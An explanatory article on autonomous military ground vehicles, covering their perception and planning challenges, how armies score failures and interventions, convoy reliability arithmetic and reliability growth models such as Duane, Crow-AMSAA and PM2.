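# Autonomous military ground vehicles: how they are tested, made reliable and brought into full-scale use

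## What is an autonomous military ground vehicle, and why is it hard to test?

An autonomous military ground vehicle is a land vehicle that can drive itself for at least part of a mission with nobody aboard. It is one kind of uncrewed ground vehicle, a class that also includes machines a soldier steers from a distance. It differs from those machines in having software that senses the surroundings, chooses a path and works the steering, throttle and brakes. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats autonomy as the delegation of a task to a machine, which then carries it out without external control. Armies want such vehicles mainly because crews are killed while moving supplies, weapons or wounded soldiers near an enemy.

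The American effort dates from 1984, when the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, began work with the Army on an Autonomous Land Vehicle. According to Eckman in *Forterra*, an investment researcher's profile of a company that makes self-driving equipment, the vehicle never came close to reliable use in combat. DARPA staged two desert races, the Grand Challenges, in 2004 and 2005. Rasouli and Tsotsos (2018), in *Joint Attention in Driver-Pedestrian Interaction*, report that none of the 15 finalists completed the first 240 km course and the best covered 11.78 km. The next year five cars finished a 212 km course, and Stanford's won in just under 6 hours 53 minutes. By then roadside bombs were killing American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan. Eckman puts their share of US military deaths from 2006 to 2021 at 48 per cent in Iraq and 45 per cent in Afghanistan.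 The news site Breaking Defense traces the Army's push for driverless supply convoys to those attacks.

### The main kinds of vehicle

Engineers usually make supply trucks autonomous by adding a kit of sensors, computers and actuators to vehicles the army already owns. The kit requires a truck whose steering, brakes and throttle respond to electrical commands, so engineers must first convert many older military trucks. The main American example is the Palletized Load System, a heavy cargo truck from Oshkosh Defense. Breaking Defense reported that by 2021 the Army's 41st Transportation Company had received 60 self-driving systems for testing.

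Light off-road vehicles are smaller and faster. Two American start-ups, Overland AI and Scout AI, build theirs on the chassis of the Polaris RZR, a commercial off-road buggy. Eckman notes that a third company, Applied Intuition, took ten days to convert the Army's Infantry Squad Vehicle to drive itself. Ten days is far too short to learn how often a vehicle will fail.

Even smaller robots carry an infantry squad's equipment, bring supplies forward or take casualties back. Ukraine uses many of these, including the locally made TerMIT and the Estonian THeMIS.

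Armed vehicles range from small robots with a gun mount to the US Marine Corps' uncrewed missile launcher, a light truck chassis that carries an anti-ship missile. The US Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle effort aimed to take soldiers out of smaller fighting vehicles. Driving and shooting are separate functions, so an armed vehicle may drive itself while a soldier makes every decision to fire. American policy reserves the term "autonomous weapon system" for a system that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator.

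### From remote control to choosing a route

In teleoperation, a soldier makes all the driving decisions from a distance, so control of the vehicle depends on the quality of the communications link. In a leader-follower convoy, a person drives the first truck and the others follow by themselves. The driver still makes the hardest judgement, which is whether the ground is passable, because ground that has just carried the lead truck will probably carry the next one. In waypoint navigation, a person sets a series of points, and the software must judge the ground and find its own way between them. A still more autonomous vehicle receives only a destination or a task and works out the whole route.

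Military buyers have mostly asked for the earlier steps. When the US Army sought commercial kits in 2023, its open-ended list of desired missions included convoy driving, waypoint navigation and teleoperation, but not independent choice of route.

Civilian engineers rate driving automation on a six-level scale, from 0 (a human does everything) to 5 (the system drives anywhere, in any conditions). Systems at levels 3 and 4 both drive in a specific environment, but only those at level 3 may need a human when something fails. For an army, most of the difficulty lies in that environment. A truck that needs no help on a dry gravel road may need it constantly in a wet forest, so a claim about autonomy means little without the operating conditions for which the vehicle is approved: terrain, weather, speed, light, traffic and threat.

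The Department of Defense instead classifies systems by the human's role. A human "in the loop" approves each decision, a human "on the loop" watches and steps in when necessary, and a system with the human "out of the loop" runs without oversight. One vehicle may operate in all three ways during a single mission, so testers have to examine it with and without human help, and during the handovers. An intervention is any moment when a person must take over, stop or free a vehicle that was driving itself.

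### The driving loop, and a ditch in tall grass

Suppose a light vehicle is crossing a meadow at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) towards a one-metre-wide ditch under tall grass. Many times a second, its software senses the surroundings, locates the vehicle, plans a path and sends commands to the controls.

These vehicles sense their surroundings largely with cameras and with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Ditches are harder to detect from far away than rocks, because a rock rises above the ground and reflects the pulses, while a ditch exposes only a thin strip of its far wall. For a sensor at height $H$ and a ditch of width $w$ at range $R$, the strip fills an angle of roughly $Hw/(R(R+w))$, a formula that *An Analytic Model for Negative Obstacle Detection with Lidar* (2021) takes from earlier work. A rock of height $h$ fills about $h/R$. Doubling the range therefore halves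 the rock's angle but cuts the ditch's to about a quarter.

The range that matters is the distance the vehicle needs to stop:

$$R_{stop} = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g} + vT + B$$

Here $v$ is speed, $\mu$ the friction of the ground, $g$ gravity, $T$ the reaction time and $B$ a safety margin. With the paper's off-road values ($\mu$ = 0.65, $T$ = 0.25 s, $B$ = 2 m), a vehicle needs 5.2 m to stop from 5 m/s and 12.3 m from 10 m/s. For a lidar mounted 2 m up, the visible part of our ditch at stopping distance spans about 3.5 degrees at 5 m/s and 0.7 degrees at 10 m/s. A rock 60 cm tall would still span 2.8 degrees at the longer distance.

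The same paper reports simulations in which a vehicle with a roof-mounted lidar approached a hole 1 m across and 0.6 m deep, 25 times at each of seven speeds between 2.5 and 17.5 m/s. The software detected the hole in none of the 175 runs. With the lidar on a drone 40 m above the ground, it usually detected the hole, at ranges of 60 to 110 m depending on speed and sensor. A ground vehicle might still find a ditch with a different detection method, since this one needed enough laser points inside the hole to measure its shape and others use other cues. However, the simulated ground was fairly flat and the hole was in plain view, and grass would have made detection harder.

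Next, the vehicle must locate itself, because a hazard on its map is useful only if the vehicle's position on that map is accurate. *AlphaTruck* (Rana, Thorpe and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works on a one-fifth-scale truck from the University of Texas at Austin and the Army Research Laboratory. The software compares successive lidar scans, adds measurements of acceleration and rotation, and updates its estimate of position and orientation about 200 times a second. It doesn't use wheel rotation, which is misleading when the wheels slip. A heading error of only five degrees puts one end of a three-metre vehicle about 26 cm out of place. Large errors can have trivial causes. In one field run reported in *Air-Ground Collaboration for Language-Specified Missions in Unknown Environments* (2025), leaves blowing around the lidar made the position estimate drift beyond recovery.

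To plan its path, the small truck's software simulates 600 possible two-second sequences of steering and throttle and blends them into one command, giving more weight to the better sequences. It repeats this up to 50 times a second. *Multistep Belief Space Dynamics Learning For Risk-Aware Control* (Gibson, Vlahov and colleagues, 2026) describes a full-size Polaris buggy that used about 18,000 sequences of five seconds each. DARPA, the agency behind the off-road programme RACER, helped fund the work. To keep the buggy out of ditches, its map marks any area where the lidar returns too few points to locate the ground as "unknown space", and the planner treats that area as a solid obstacle. The buggy can stop from top speed in less than five seconds, so a plan that avoids unknown space for five seconds always leaves it room to stop.

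In the meadow, the vehicle slows down because the grass hides the ground, whether or not a ditch is there. It speeds up again once it is close enough for the lidar to fill in the gap, but it loses time in all tall grass. On one run of about 3.3 km, the buggy averaged 6.2 m/s, slowing where grass left unknown space. The run ended at a creek, where reflections off the water made the map show a deep ditch that did not exist. To maintain speed, the software does not apply the unknown-space rule where the cameras classify the ground as a trail. This works as long as the cameras are right and the trail is intact.

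Control turns the plan into steering, throttle and braking. Sensing and planning take time, so every command is based on slightly old information. At 10 m/s, a vehicle travels a metre during a delay of a tenth of a second. Rana and colleagues found that correcting for the delay clearly improved the small truck's path-following. Grip is also uncertain. The buggy slid sideways in mud at up to 5 m/s, and its software did not predict the slide because it did not estimate friction from the ground's appearance. The buggy hit nothing, partly because the planner widened its safety margins once the slide began.

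Ditches remain a weakness. Gibson and colleagues report that hitting them too fast was the main cause of serious vehicle damage in the project, and the runs they present come from places where the sensing worked well. The problem was already known in 2007, when *Night-time negative obstacle detection for off-road autonomous navigation* described ditches that span only a few camera pixels at stopping distance. A recent public system, *An Open-Source LiDAR and Monocular Off-Road Autonomous Navigation Stack* (2026), cannot tell high grass from trees or rocks and leaves ditches to future work. Treating all grass as a wall makes a vehicle keep stopping or detouring, but treating it all as harmless will eventually lead to the loss of a vehicle in a ditch.

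These vehicles are hard to test partly because the same visible failure can have many causes. A vehicle may halt at the edge of the grass because of caution, a bad position estimate or a hot computer. Heat slowed the small truck's processor enough to cause navigation failures, and Rana and colleagues report that much of their development effort went into diagnosing failed runs.

### How this differs from a robotaxi

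Off road, a vehicle often has neither the lane markings nor the detailed, premade map that a robotaxi usually has. According to *Verti-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for driving on rough terrain, vibration and irregular scenery disturb the position estimate, the software must distinguish gravel from grass as well as free space from obstacles, and the planner must consider wheel slip and stability as well as collisions. A map made in advance can help where one exists. *Air-Ground Collaboration for Language-Specified Missions in Unknown Environments* describes a ground robot that was given a satellite-based map partly to keep it away from ditches it could not detect.

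Satellite navigation and radio links are unreliable in remote country even in peacetime, and in war an enemy jams them. The driving software therefore has to run on board. When the leaf-struck robot lost communications in another run, it could no longer plan, because its planning depended on querying a language model over the link.

Military vehicles also carry changing loads, and sometimes weapons. Gibson and colleagues' software estimates rollover risk using a fixed height for the centre of gravity. That is reasonable for one buggy, but a truck would need a new figure each time it was loaded with ammunition or emptied.

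Test data is also scarce. A robotaxi company can send a large fleet over the same streets every day, but armies have tens of test vehicles, and each is expensive to run and to repair or replace. Rana and colleagues put the cost of one full-size research vehicle, with its sensors and software, at around $150,000. Published trials can cover very short distances. In *When to Ask for Help* (2026), a small research vehicle working without help from a drone needed ten manual interventions in its runs over a 563 m route. Testers also cannot simply repeat a run to gather more data, because driving over the ground can change it. Gibson and colleagues noticed that their buggy flattened the grass and bushes into a faint trail, and later runs over the same ground became faster with no change to the software.

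Enemy behaviour is the one difference from civilian driving that more test driving cannot resolve. Developers can record civilian traffic, but they cannot record how a future opponent will act, and the Department of Defense warns that adversaries hide their plans and tactics and try to mislead observers. A vehicle with an excellent record on a training area may still meet something on its first day of war that nobody thought to include in the test.

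### Test stages, and who answers for safety

Armies distinguish between two kinds of test. Developmental tests take place while engineers are still building the system, to find faults and check the vehicle against its specifications. In operational tests, ordinary soldiers use the vehicle in realistic missions, and evaluators judge whether it is useful and dependable in their hands. For the ditch, a developmental test might measure how far away the software detects trenches of known width at several speeds. In an operational test, a supply unit would cross unfamiliar country at night with a deadline, and evaluators would count what arrived. Full-scale use comes later, when ordinary units operate the vehicle routinely, in planned numbers, without the developer's staff standing by.

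Even the developmental test is harder than it sounds, because someone has to write down what correct behaviour is. In the guidebook's example, a robot arm must not touch objects but must also pick up a tool, so the two requirements contradict each other as written. "Avoid vegetation" and "take the shortest safe path across the meadow" would conflict in the same way.

The specification for a crewed vehicle leaves out much of the knowledge needed to drive it safely, because the driver supplies it. A driver might see the grass move oddly, remember that fields in the area have drains, and get out to look. The Department of Defense describes the human operator as an independent layer of safety, built on years of training and experience. Without a driver, that knowledge has to be built into the design, and responsibility for safety moves from the user to the designer, developer and tester. Testers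 must then argue that hazards are absent, which is harder than showing that they are present. Crewed vehicles are not a perfect standard for comparison, because accidents with American military systems kill people every year despite highly trained operators, according to the department's guidebook.

How much responsibility shifts depends on how much of the driving the army has delegated. A soldier who teleoperates a vehicle over a good link is still its driver. When one soldier supervises several self-driving vehicles through delayed video, that soldier is nominally in charge of all of them but may not see a hazard, such as a ditch, until a vehicle has driven into it. The guidebook lists remote or time-lagged oversight among the conditions that make safety harder to ensure.

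## What counts as a failure when no one is driving?

Armies measure the reliability of a crewed vehicle by dividing the miles it drives by the number of times it fails. The miles come from an odometer, but the number of failures depends on a written definition and the people who apply it. The usual definitions rely on a crew to drive the vehicle, notice faults and fix the small ones.

### How armies score a breakdown

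During a trial, test staff log everything that goes wrong, then sort the incidents by rules the programme has already agreed. In a manual published by SaRS, Britain's Safety and Reliability Society, those rules start from the functions essential to a mission. For a supply truck, these would include moving, steering and stopping. A broken fuel pump that ends the trip is an operational mission failure, while a broken cab heater is a lesser fault that takes maintenance time but doesn't count against the mission reliability figure.

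Some definitions of failure leave out small faults. An American artillery specification counts a malfunction as a failure only if the crew cannot fix it within five minutes or is not allowed to. By that rule, a loose battery cable that the driver reseats in three minutes is not a failure. Such specifications also tend to exclude scheduled parts replacement, accidents, and malfunctions caused by abuse or by ignoring the manual.

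Doubtful incidents go to a scoring conference, where representatives of the user, the developer and the tester decide whether to count them against the vehicle. The conference may also revise old scores once its members agree that a modification has fixed a fault, so a programme's adjusted figure can be better than its raw one. The British call this incident sentencing, and the defence standard *Reliability and Maintainability Data Collection and Classification* (DEFSTAN, 2007) provides for an Incident Sentencing Committee. An older UK Ministry of Defence standard follows NATO's 1982 guidelines for classifying incidents on tracked and wheeled vehicles.

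### A crewed yardstick: the Joint Light Tactical Vehicle

In November 2014 the US Army and Marine Corps compared three bidders' prototypes of the Joint Light Tactical Vehicle, an armoured truck meant to replace part of the Humvee fleet. Soldiers at Fort Stewart, Georgia, completed three 96-hour scenarios and marines completed one, with armoured Humvees for comparison. *JLTV FoV*, an entry in the fiscal 2015 annual report of the Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, gives the results. The requirement was an average of 2,400 miles between operational mission failures. Oshkosh's vehicle averaged 7,051, Lockheed Martin's 1,271 and AM General's 526, while the armoured Humvee averaged 2,968. The Defense Daily article *Oshkosh JLTV Five Times More Reliable Than Lockheed* gives the Humvee figure as 2,986, evidently by swapping two digits.

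These averages look more precise than they are. The annual report gives neither the miles driven nor the number of failures, and one failure in 7,051 miles would produce the same average as ten in 70,510. According to DOT&E, the Army planned a much longer reliability test, of 96,000 miles, for the production vehicles. A vehicle that exactly met the requirement would fail about 40 times over that distance, which is enough to give a fairly stable average.

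DOT&E reports that the Army also used a narrower measure in developmental tests on proving grounds, the mean miles between *hardware* mission failures. Defense Daily puts the requirement for this measure at 3,800 miles. If both requirements applied to the same driving, they allowed about one mission failure every 6,500 miles from causes other than hardware. On a driverless vehicle, that allowance would have to cover every mistake the driving software makes.

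Scoring decisions can also be worth a lot of money. The Army used reliability scores from the proving ground in its estimate of what each bid would cost over time, and Lockheed Martin challenged those scores in court after losing a $6.7 billion contract. Companies will probably fight harder over whether an autonomous truck was right to stop for a bush than they do over broken hardware.

### What changes without a driver

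With nobody aboard to fix it, a loose battery cable ends the mission unless a soldier can reach the truck. The same chassis with the same faults therefore scores worse than it did with a crew.

Driving errors can push the score the other way. When a soldier takes a wrong turn or gets a truck bogged, the exclusions for accidents and misuse keep much of the error out of the reliability figure. When a self-driving vehicle does the same, the product under test has made the error. If scorers kept the old exclusions and a truck drove itself into a ditch, they would record an accident and the truck's reliability figure would not fall.

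The Department of Defense suggests tracking major failures, minor failures, loss of control and incorrect decisions as an autonomous system develops. This is a useful start because a wrong decision counts even when nothing breaks. But the list sets no thresholds, so programmes have to write their own. The five incidents below show how much those thresholds affect what counts as a failure. The scoring proposed for each incident is a judgement. It relies on separate records of whether the mission succeeded, how much human help it took, and whether the vehicle behaved safely and sensibly. One incident may need an entry in several of these records.

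Suppose a truck stops for a bush it could have driven over. If it moves off by itself after 20 seconds, scorers should log a delay. If a soldier has to release it, they should log an intervention. If nobody can release it in time to make the delivery, they should log an operational mission failure. The time limit needs rethinking, because a truck that stands still for five minutes under enemy observation can be destroyed. A similar problem arose in crewed trials at Fort Stewart, where units had to wait while the new vehicles adjusted their suspension and tyre pressure. DOT&E found that in some missions the slow adjustment left them more exposed to threats. A high figure for miles between failures, such as Oshkosh's, does not account for this added exposure.

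When a vehicle loses its radio link, scorers need to judge both the cause of the loss and the vehicle's response. A broken radio is a vehicle fault, a hill in the way is an operating condition, and jamming is enemy action. Whatever the cause, the vehicle should do what its specification requires, such as halting, carrying on or returning to the last point with a signal. The Pentagon guide *Reliability and Maintainability (R&M) Engineering Management Body of Knowledge* (Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, 2025) describes software that fails to detect and respond to hardware, sensor and communication faults as a frequently overlooked failure mode. It recommends that specifications cover such faults explicitly. So if a truck is required to keep driving without a link but stops when jammed, scorers should count the stop as a failure of the truck, even though an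 enemy caused the jamming.

The five-minute rule is most misleading for remote nudges. Suppose a truck halts at a fallen branch, an operator several kilometres away steers it round in 30 seconds, and it drives on. If the operator counts as crew, the crew has fixed the problem in time and the stop is not a failure. A truck that needed such a nudge every half mile could then finish a trial with a perfect reliability record. Scorers should log each nudge as an intervention and record how long it occupied the operator. If the programme is meant to let one soldier supervise nine trucks, they should also check whether the number and length of the nudges still allow it.

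A wrong but harmless route leaves even less to score. If the truck takes a track two kilometres longer than necessary and arrives later than necessary but within its deadline, without anyone touching the controls, it has made an incorrect decision but has not failed its mission. The decision should still be recorded, because the same way of choosing routes might later take the truck along an exposed ridge. Deciding which route was right is harder, and the Department of Defense acknowledges that assessing tasks with complex decisions involves some subjectivity. A programme can reduce disagreement by setting limits in advance, for example on extra distance and on areas the vehicle must not enter.

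Near misses may not appear in the test results. If a truck passes a soldier with 30 cm to spare, the mission still counts as a success, the intervention count stays at zero and the reliability figure doesn't change. Test staff can identify the event only if they set a minimum clearance beforehand and recorded enough data to measure it. If a safety operator brakes first, nobody can be sure whether the truck would have stopped by itself. Either way, the incident belongs in the safety record, and engineers can replay the sensor data through the software to estimate what the truck would have done.

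### Interventions, disengagements, missions and workload

The obvious replacement for miles between failures is distance between interventions. Paz, Lai and colleagues (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics*, measured this for a small electric vehicle delivering mail on a university campus in San Diego. Over 89.9 km of self-driving, the vehicle went an average of 380 m, or 106 seconds, between interventions. The average distance fell from 414 m in summer to 283 m in autumn, which the researchers attribute mainly to students returning and filling the routes.

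Comparisons between vehicles are much weaker still. *Model Predictive Control for Aggressive Driving Over Uneven Terrain* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier off-road system that averaged four interventions over 1.6 km, or one every 400 m. That is almost the same as the mail vehicle's score, but it does not show that the two drive equally well. Han and colleagues point out that off-road researchers have no standard for difficulty, so the terrain and the performance they expect vary drastically.

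A developer can exploit this without falsifying anything. A truck might need help every 10 miles on gravel and every mile in forest. Over 100 miles split evenly between the two, it would need 55 interventions, or one every 1.8 miles. With 90 miles on gravel and 10 in forest, the same truck would need 19, or one every 5.3 miles, nearly tripling its score. The Department of Defense gives a related warning that most of the models behind curves tracking performance over time do not account for changes in the environment. It also describes certifying a vehicle task by task, much as soldiers qualify for one job before the next. That would at least tie a figure to a stated task, and a tester could then set the route before the developer saw it.

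The safety operator affects the results almost as much as the route does. A cautious operator takes over at the first doubt, which shortens the distance between interventions but helps avoid collisions and failed missions. A relaxed one has the opposite effect. An operator can also take over just before every difficult stretch, and if the team logs those takeovers as planned, the self-driving miles exclude the hardest ground. In the San Diego trial, one safety driver made all the interventions, which kept the scoring consistent but made every result depend on how cautious that driver was.

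Californian road-test reports count disengagements, which cover less than interventions do. A disengagement is when a vehicle leaves self-driving mode because of a fault or a safety concern, so the count can leave out cases where an operator sends a stuck truck a new waypoint while the software keeps driving. Developers also have some freedom to decide what counts as a safety concern. Paz and colleagues complain that most of the public reports do not relate the number of disengagements to distance or time, even though five in 10 miles is very different from five in 10,000.

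Mission completion is closer to what a commander cares about, but it depends only loosely on reliability. At Fort Stewart, the Oshkosh vehicle went 13 times as far between failures as AM General's, but DOT&E reports that its platoons completed 15 of 24 missions, compared with 13 for AM General's and 12 for Lockheed Martin's. Combat losses explain most of the failed missions for the Oshkosh and Lockheed Martin vehicles. AM General's suffered fewer losses but had reliability failures that slowed the unit down on nine missions. With only 24 missions each, a gap of two or three could easily be chance. Short routes and generous deadlines raise the completion rate, and so does a safety operator who rescues the vehicle, unless missions that needed a rescue count as failures.

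The Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024) requires evaluators to consider user workload, situational awareness and trust alongside the reliability of hardware and software. The San Diego figures show why the workload of the people supervising matters. The safety driver had control for an average of 12.5 seconds at each intervention, or about 10 per cent of the driving time in total. Nine such vehicles would take up roughly 94 per cent of one remote driver's time, even if no two needed help at once and the driver could grasp each situation instantly. In practice, vehicles would queue for help. Testers can also make workload look low by choosing an easy route or putting a second person at the console, and a low reading may mean only that the operator has stopped watching.

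None of these numbers would be safe to write into a contract by itself. The distance between interventions is probably the most informative during development, if the route, speed, weather and takeover rules stay fixed. To decide whether to buy, an army would also need to know how many missions the vehicles completed without rescue and how many soldiers those missions required.

### Nine trucks, 100 miles

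The mean miles an army needs depend on how many trucks have to arrive. Suppose nine follower trucks each drive 100 miles behind a crewed leader. If failures occur independently and at a constant rate of one every $M$ miles, the convoy can expect $900/M$ failures among the followers, and the chance of having none is

$$P = e^{-900/M}$$

At the Joint Light Tactical Vehicle's requirement of 2,400 miles, a single truck has a 96 per cent chance of finishing without a mission failure, but the chance that all nine do so is only 69 per cent. The table applies the formula to the Fort Stewart figures, assuming nine vehicles of each type made the trip.

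| Vehicle or target | Mean miles between operational mission failure | Chance that none of nine fails in 100 miles |
|---|---|---|
| AM General | 526 | 18% |
| Lockheed Martin | 1,271 | 49% |
| Requirement | 2,400 | 69% |
| Armoured Humvee | 2,968 | 74% |
| Oshkosh | 7,051 | 88% |
| Needed for a 90% chance | about 8,500 | 90% |

Even the best of the three bidders falls short of 90 per cent, and these were crewed vehicles whose drivers could fix small faults. Failures of the autonomy kit would add to those of the chassis. Even with error-free software, the convoy could not reach 90 per cent on a chassis that broke down once every 7,051 miles.

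The answer also depends heavily on how the army defines success. If eight trucks out of nine are enough, and the others can get round the one that stops, the chance of success rises from 69 to 95 per cent for trucks that average 2,400 miles between failures. If success means that no truck needs human help, the chance falls sharply. Followers that each needed help once every 100 miles would average nine interventions a trip between them, and would complete about one trip in 8,000 without any.

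The weakest assumption here is that the trucks fail independently. Engines mostly wear out one at a time, but nine trucks running the same software may all stop at the same washed-out track. If all nine always failed together, the mean distance between failures would still be 2,400 miles, but the chance of a trouble-free trip would be 96 per cent instead of 69. In the other 4 per cent of trips, the army would lose the use of every follower at once.

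## How does reliability growth work, and how is it planned?

The first prototypes of a new vehicle usually fail far more often than an army can accept. Engineers drive them until something fails, work out why, and change the design. The resulting rise in reliability is called reliability growth. Before testing starts, planners use mathematical models of this growth to estimate how many miles the programme will have to drive. The estimate depends so heavily on a few assumptions that the same fleet of test vehicles might need a month or nearly two years to finish testing.

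### Test, find, fix and retest

The traditional American cycle for improving reliability is "test, analyze, and fix". As the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) describes it, engineers test a complete system, trace each failure to its root cause and change the design, the software or the way the factory builds it. They then test again to confirm that the change worked and introduced no new faults. Replacing a broken part with an identical one gets the vehicle moving again, but the new part will fail at the same rate.

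Suppose a truck fails 20 times in 1,000 miles, or once every 50 miles, and a badly routed cable causes eight of those failures. If rerouting the cable prevents 70 per cent of the cable failures, they drop from 8 to 2.4 per 1,000 miles, and total failures drop from 20 to 14.4. The truck then averages 69 miles between failures. The 70 per cent is the fix effectiveness, the share of a fault's failure rate that a correction removes.

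A fault that causes one failure every 10,000 miles has about a 90 per cent chance of staying hidden during the first 1,000 miles, and removing it completely would raise the average distance between failures only from 50 miles to 50.25. Reliability tends to grow quickly at first and then slow down because testing exposes the frequent faults early, and fixing those brings the largest gains. The rare fault matters later. If the truck has to average 2,400 miles between failures, as the Joint Light Tactical Vehicle did, that one fault would cause about a quarter of the failures the requirement allows.

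The Department of Defense's *Reliability Growth Management* (2011), a handbook for planning and tracking reliability growth, says the pace of growth depends on how fast testing exposes faults, how long engineers take to diagnose each fault and approve and install a fix, how many of the faults they fix, and how much of each fault a fix removes. Diagnosis is likely to be slow on a self-driving vehicle, because one symptom can have many causes. The handbook also warns that prototypes have serious unforeseen deficiencies even when they "simply" combine existing systems. A truck with an autonomy kit is one such prototype.

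### Duane's rule

In 1964 J. T. Duane published a pattern found in test records for complex aircraft accessories. On logarithmic axes, the cumulative number of failures rose in roughly a straight line with cumulative test time. With miles in place of hours, and in the form that SaRS's *Reliability Growth Models* gives, the rule is

$$M_c(T) = \frac{T}{N(T)} = M_s\left(\frac{T}{T_s}\right)^{a}$$

Here $T$ is the total test miles so far, $N(T)$ is the number of failures in those miles, and $M_c$ is the cumulative mean miles between failures. $M_s$ is the value of $M_c$ at $T_s$, the mileage where plotting begins, and $a$ is the growth rate. If $a$ is zero, reliability is not changing, and if $a$ is negative, it is getting worse.

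The cumulative mean is too pessimistic about a vehicle that has improved, because it includes early failures from faults that engineers have since corrected. The current mean, $M$, is higher:

$$M(T) = \frac{M_c(T)}{1-a}$$

The divisor comes from the slope of $N$ plotted against $T$. If $M_c$ rises as $T^a$, then $N$ rises as $T^{1-a}$, and the slope at any mileage is $1-a$ times the average number of failures per mile up to that point.

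Return to the truck with 20 failures in its first 1,000 miles, and suppose it needs a current mean of 500 miles. Its cumulative mean at 1,000 miles is 50, so the programme has to drive until

$$\frac{50}{1-a}\left(\frac{T}{1{,}000}\right)^{a} = 500$$

| Growth rate $a$ | Test miles needed | Expected failures on the way |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 656,000 | about 1,870 |
| 0.4 | 88,000 | about 290 |
| 0.5 | 25,000 | 100 |

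Ten test vehicles each driving 100 miles a day would cover 25,000 miles in 25 days and 656,000 miles in 656 days. The Army planned 96,000 miles for the reliability test of its production Joint Light Tactical Vehicles, so 656,000 miles is nearly seven times as far. Engineers in the slower programme would also have to diagnose almost 19 times as many failures, which may be harder than driving the extra miles.

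So the growth rate is the most important number in the plan, and planners have to choose it before they have any data. The National Research Council recommends basing it on similar systems that have already been through developmental and operational testing, ideally ones that share components. Its panel could not determine whether programmes commonly do this. Very few self-driving off-road vehicles have such a history, so their early values of $a$ are largely guesses.

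### The Crow-AMSAA model

Duane's rule describes a curve but not how far real failures will scatter around it. In 1974 Larry Crow gave it a statistical form, which the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA) then popularised. In the Crow-AMSAA model, the expected number of failures after $t$ miles is

$$N(t) = \lambda t^{\beta}, \qquad \beta = 1 - a$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the overall scale. Failures become rarer if $\beta$ is below 1, stay equally frequent if it is 1, and become more frequent if it is above 1. The failure rate at $t$ miles is $\lambda\beta t^{\beta-1}$, and the current mean number of miles between failures is 1 divided by that rate. The actual number of failures follows a Poisson distribution with mean $N(t)$, and the counts in separate stretches of driving are independent. In the example, $\lambda$ is about 0.16 if $\beta$ is 0.7 and about 0.63 if $\beta$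 is 0.5. Both pairs give 20 expected failures by 1,000 miles.

Once testing is under way, analysts can estimate $\beta$ from the mileage at each failure. If $n$ failures occur at $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_n$ during a test of $T$ miles, the standard estimate is

$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln(T/t_i)}$$

Failures that bunch towards the start make the sum larger and $\hat{\beta}$ smaller, which indicates growth.

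However, a growth rate estimated from only a few failures is very uncertain. Suppose the truck's first 20 failures give an estimated rate of 0.3. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.57, so the truck might not be improving at all, or it could reach 500 miles within a month of driving. After 100 failures, the same estimate would have an interval of about 0.16 to 0.43, which still leaves a very wide range of possible test lengths.

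The interval also assumes that the model is right, and the National Research Council gives several reasons to doubt it. In the model, reliability rises smoothly with every mile, even while nobody is changing the design, whereas real growth comes in steps when engineers install fixes. The model also treats every mile as equivalent. If a programme tests in the cold, fixes what fails and then moves to a hot place, reliability may fall even though the vehicle has fewer faults. A self-driving truck that moved from wet forest to a gravel road would appear to become more reliable without any fixes.

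Reliability also has no upper limit in Duane's rule and the Crow-AMSAA model, so with any positive growth rate, enough driving will achieve any reliability target.

### PM2 and the growth ceiling

The Army's model for planning reliability growth is the Planning Model based on Projection Methodology (PM2). An Army memorandum of June 2011 required growth curves based on PM2 for the service's largest programmes, and for those in the next tier down if reliability mattered to operations. The Army Test and Evaluation Command could specify another method for an unusual system.

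In PM2, a vehicle has a very large number of faults, each causing failures independently and at its own rate. A planner supplies the initial mean miles between failures, $M_{initial}$, and two fractions. The first, $s$, which the handbook calls the management strategy, is the share of the initial failure rate that comes from faults the programme would correct if it found them. The second, $d$, is the average fix effectiveness.

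If testing exposed every correctable fault and engineers fixed them all, the failure rate would fall by the fraction $s \times d$. The mean miles between failures could therefore never exceed

$$M_{ceiling} = \frac{M_{initial}}{1 - s\,d}$$

With an initial mean of 50 miles, $s$ = 0.95 and $d$ = 0.7, the ceiling is 50/0.335, or about 149 miles. Further testing cannot raise this truck's mean to 500 miles. The programme would need either fixes that remove about 95 per cent of each fault's failure rate on average, or a redesign whose first prototypes already average more than about 168 miles. Yet under Duane's rule with a growth rate of 0.5, a truck with 20 failures in its first 1,000 miles reaches a mean of 500 miles after 25,000 miles of testing. A planner who uses only this older model can produce a schedule that looks sensible but assumes fixes far better than anyone expects to make.

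The share $s$ needs particular scrutiny when the vehicle is an existing truck with an autonomy kit. The Department of Defense gives commercial off-the-shelf and older inherited equipment as examples of equipment whose faults a programme may decide not to correct. An army is unlikely to redesign the axles of a truck when it already owns thousands of them, and a small order gives it little influence over the maker of a commercial lidar. If uncorrected faults account for 20 per cent of the initial failure rate instead of 5 per cent, the ceiling drops from 149 miles to 114.

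PM2 also gives the path towards the ceiling. After $t$ test miles, the faults that testing has exposed account for a share $t/(t+c)$ of the correctable failure rate, where $c$ is the distance needed to expose half of it. The mean after fixes is then

$$M(t) = \frac{M_{initial}}{1 - s\,d\,\dfrac{t}{t+c}}$$

The table uses the same truck and assumes that $c$ is 2,000 miles.

| Test miles | Share of correctable failure rate exposed | Mean miles between failures after fixes |
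|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50 |
| 2,000 | 50% | 75 |
| 6,000 | 75% | 100 |
| 18,000 | 90% | 125 |
| 58,000 | 97% | 140 |
| No limit | 100% | 149 |

The first 6,000 miles double the truck's reliability. The next 52,000 add only 40 per cent.

This smooth path is idealised because it assumes that each fault is fixed as soon as it appears. Real programmes alternate between test periods and correction periods, when engineers install most of the fixes. Planners therefore replace the curve with steps and set a reliability target for each test period. They also allow for delay, because a fault that first appears in the last week of a test leaves no time to diagnose it and design a fix before the next correction period. A programme can enforce the targets by setting a minimum reliability that the vehicle must exceed before it enters the next test period.

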